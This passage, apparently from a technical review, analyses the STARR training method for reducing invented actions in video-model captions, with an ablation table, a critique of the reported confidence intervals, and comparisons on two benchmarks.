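In the main experiment, the first stage raised the paired score from 52.8 to 58.7 per cent, and the second raised it to 76.8. The EventHallusion score rose to 57.8 after the first stage and 61.3 after the second. The second stage, in which the model chose between answers, thus seems to have helped mainly on the paired test, which resembled it. In the 32B and 72B models, the second stage added only about one point to the paired score, but those models trained for far fewer steps (60 and 20, compared with 600). Huang,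 Wen and colleagues give a single figure for EventHallusion, so it isn't clear whether the models' descriptions improved.

### Actions among unrelated footage

STARR (Staged Attention Rectification and Reinforcement), the full training method of Zhu and colleagues, alters videos without changing the right answer. Its first stage uses the spliced videos described earlier, which hide a clip of an action among unrelated footage, and trains the model to write the clip's original caption. This stage uses the plain fine-tuning loss and shows the model no wrong captions. However, the clip still contains its original scene, so the model can still use the scene to guess the action.

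The next stage is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. For captions, one of the rewards depends on attention. A frozen copy of the model reads the correct caption, and the method selects the quarter of the visual tokens that receive the most attention from it. If aᵢ is the average attention that selected token i receives from the words of a new caption, the reward is

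$$R_{\text{attention}} = 0.7\,R_{\text{mean}} + 0.3\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

R_mean is higher when the selected tokens receive more attention, and the second term is higher when that attention is spread evenly among them. The constant τ sets how much unevenness the reward allows.

The selected tokens are only a rough guide to the action. About 44 per cent of them overlapped with the place and time that annotators had marked, compared with 20 per cent of randomly selected tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that the attention reward encouraged short captions, so they added a reward for appropriate length. Another reward comes from a language model that checks whether a caption avoids irrelevant details of the setting.

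The discriminative part of STARR trains the model on multiple-choice questions about the order and causes of actions. The wrong options are designed to be plausible, and the model receives a reward for each correct choice.

### What each part of STARR contributed

The blind human evaluation of 400 videos also covered the later stages of STARR. Two of the five annotators assessed each video, and their agreement was 0.82, though the paper doesn't name the statistic. MotionBench is an outside test made up of questions about movement.

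| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Captions with an unsupported action | Share of real actions mentioned | MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 66.4% | 54.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 28.8% | 70.2% | 55.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning, then GRPO | 26.6% | 71.5% | 55.7% |
| Spliced videos | 25.2% | 71.9% | 55.8% |
| Spliced videos, then GRPO | 23.5% | 72.7% | 56.2% |
| With the attention reward | 21.3% | 74.3% | 56.7% |
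| With the reward for omitting the setting | 22.3% | 73.6% | 56.6% |
| With both rewards (STARR) | 19.7% | 75.6% | 57.8% |

Human judges found unsupported actions in 19.71 per cent of the captions the model wrote after STARR training, compared with 28.76 per cent after matched plain fine-tuning. The improvement didn't come from leaving actions out, since the captions also mentioned more of the real actions (75.55 per cent, compared with 70.23 per cent). This is the most direct evidence so far that training can reduce invented events, because the judges counted false actions in text that the model wrote itself.

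In the table, the spliced videos account for 3.5 of the 9.1 points of difference between plain fine-tuning and STARR. GRPO without the two special rewards accounts for 1.7, the attention reward for 2.2 and the reward for omitting the setting for 1.6. These shares depend on the order in which the parts are added. For example, GRPO contributes 2.2 points when the model has not trained on spliced videos.

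The GRPO step uses the multiple-choice questions along with rewards for format, length and word overlap with the reference caption. The whole step had an effect of about two points. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a version without the questions, so we know only that the questions contributed at most that much, unless the other rewards worked against them. The questions may also have had an indirect effect earlier, because the fine-tuning data include explanations written by a model that had trained on such questions. The two main components, splicing and the attention reward, don't use wrong answers.

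The attention reward lowered the rate of unsupported actions, but it is also unclear whether it did so by improving attention to the action. The human evaluation doesn't show whether the captions that improved were the ones with more attention on the right tokens. Su and colleagues, by contrast, found that amplifying attention while a model was answering did not help it predict events.

The published confidence intervals for the human evaluation appear too narrow. The reported difference between STARR and the untrained model, both at four frames per second, is 11.1 points, plus or minus 2.3. With one yes/no verdict per caption on 400 videos, the margin would be at least 3.1 points, even if no caption had become worse. The researchers may have treated the two ratings of each caption as independent. For the nine-point reduction relative to plain fine-tuning, a cautious calculation that ignores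 the pairing of captions by video gives a margin of about six points, so the reduction is unlikely to be chance. The effects of the separate parts are much less certain, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

Another test supports training on spliced videos. Zhu and colleagues collected 100 pairs of videos that show different actions in the same scene, so the scene can't reveal which action took place. The model trained on spliced videos got 71 pairs right, compared with 54 after plain fine-tuning.

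### Two very different test scores

The improvement seems far larger on Zhu and colleagues' own multiple-choice test, HAU-MCQ-Bench, where STARR raised accuracy by 46.21 points, from 45.29 to 91.50 per cent. On MotionBench, STARR raised accuracy by 3.01 points. Accuracy there rose most for recognising motion (4.7 points) and the order of actions (4.8 points), but fell by 1.8 points for counting repeated actions.

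The 753 questions in the first test come from the same collection as the training questions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. About half concern videos that are also in the training set. Accuracy on new videos was almost as high, at 90.31 per cent, but those questions have the same style as the training questions. Many ask for explanations, such as how a shot-putter's left arm adds power to the throw, so they test knowledge of biomechanics as well as what the model can see. Without the video, the trained model scored 37.05 per cent, which confirms that it uses the video but doesn't show how well a model trained only on the text would do.

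Plain fine-tuning on the matched data had already raised the score on this test by 40.6 points, to 85.86 per cent, but it lowered the share of captions with an unsupported action by only one point.
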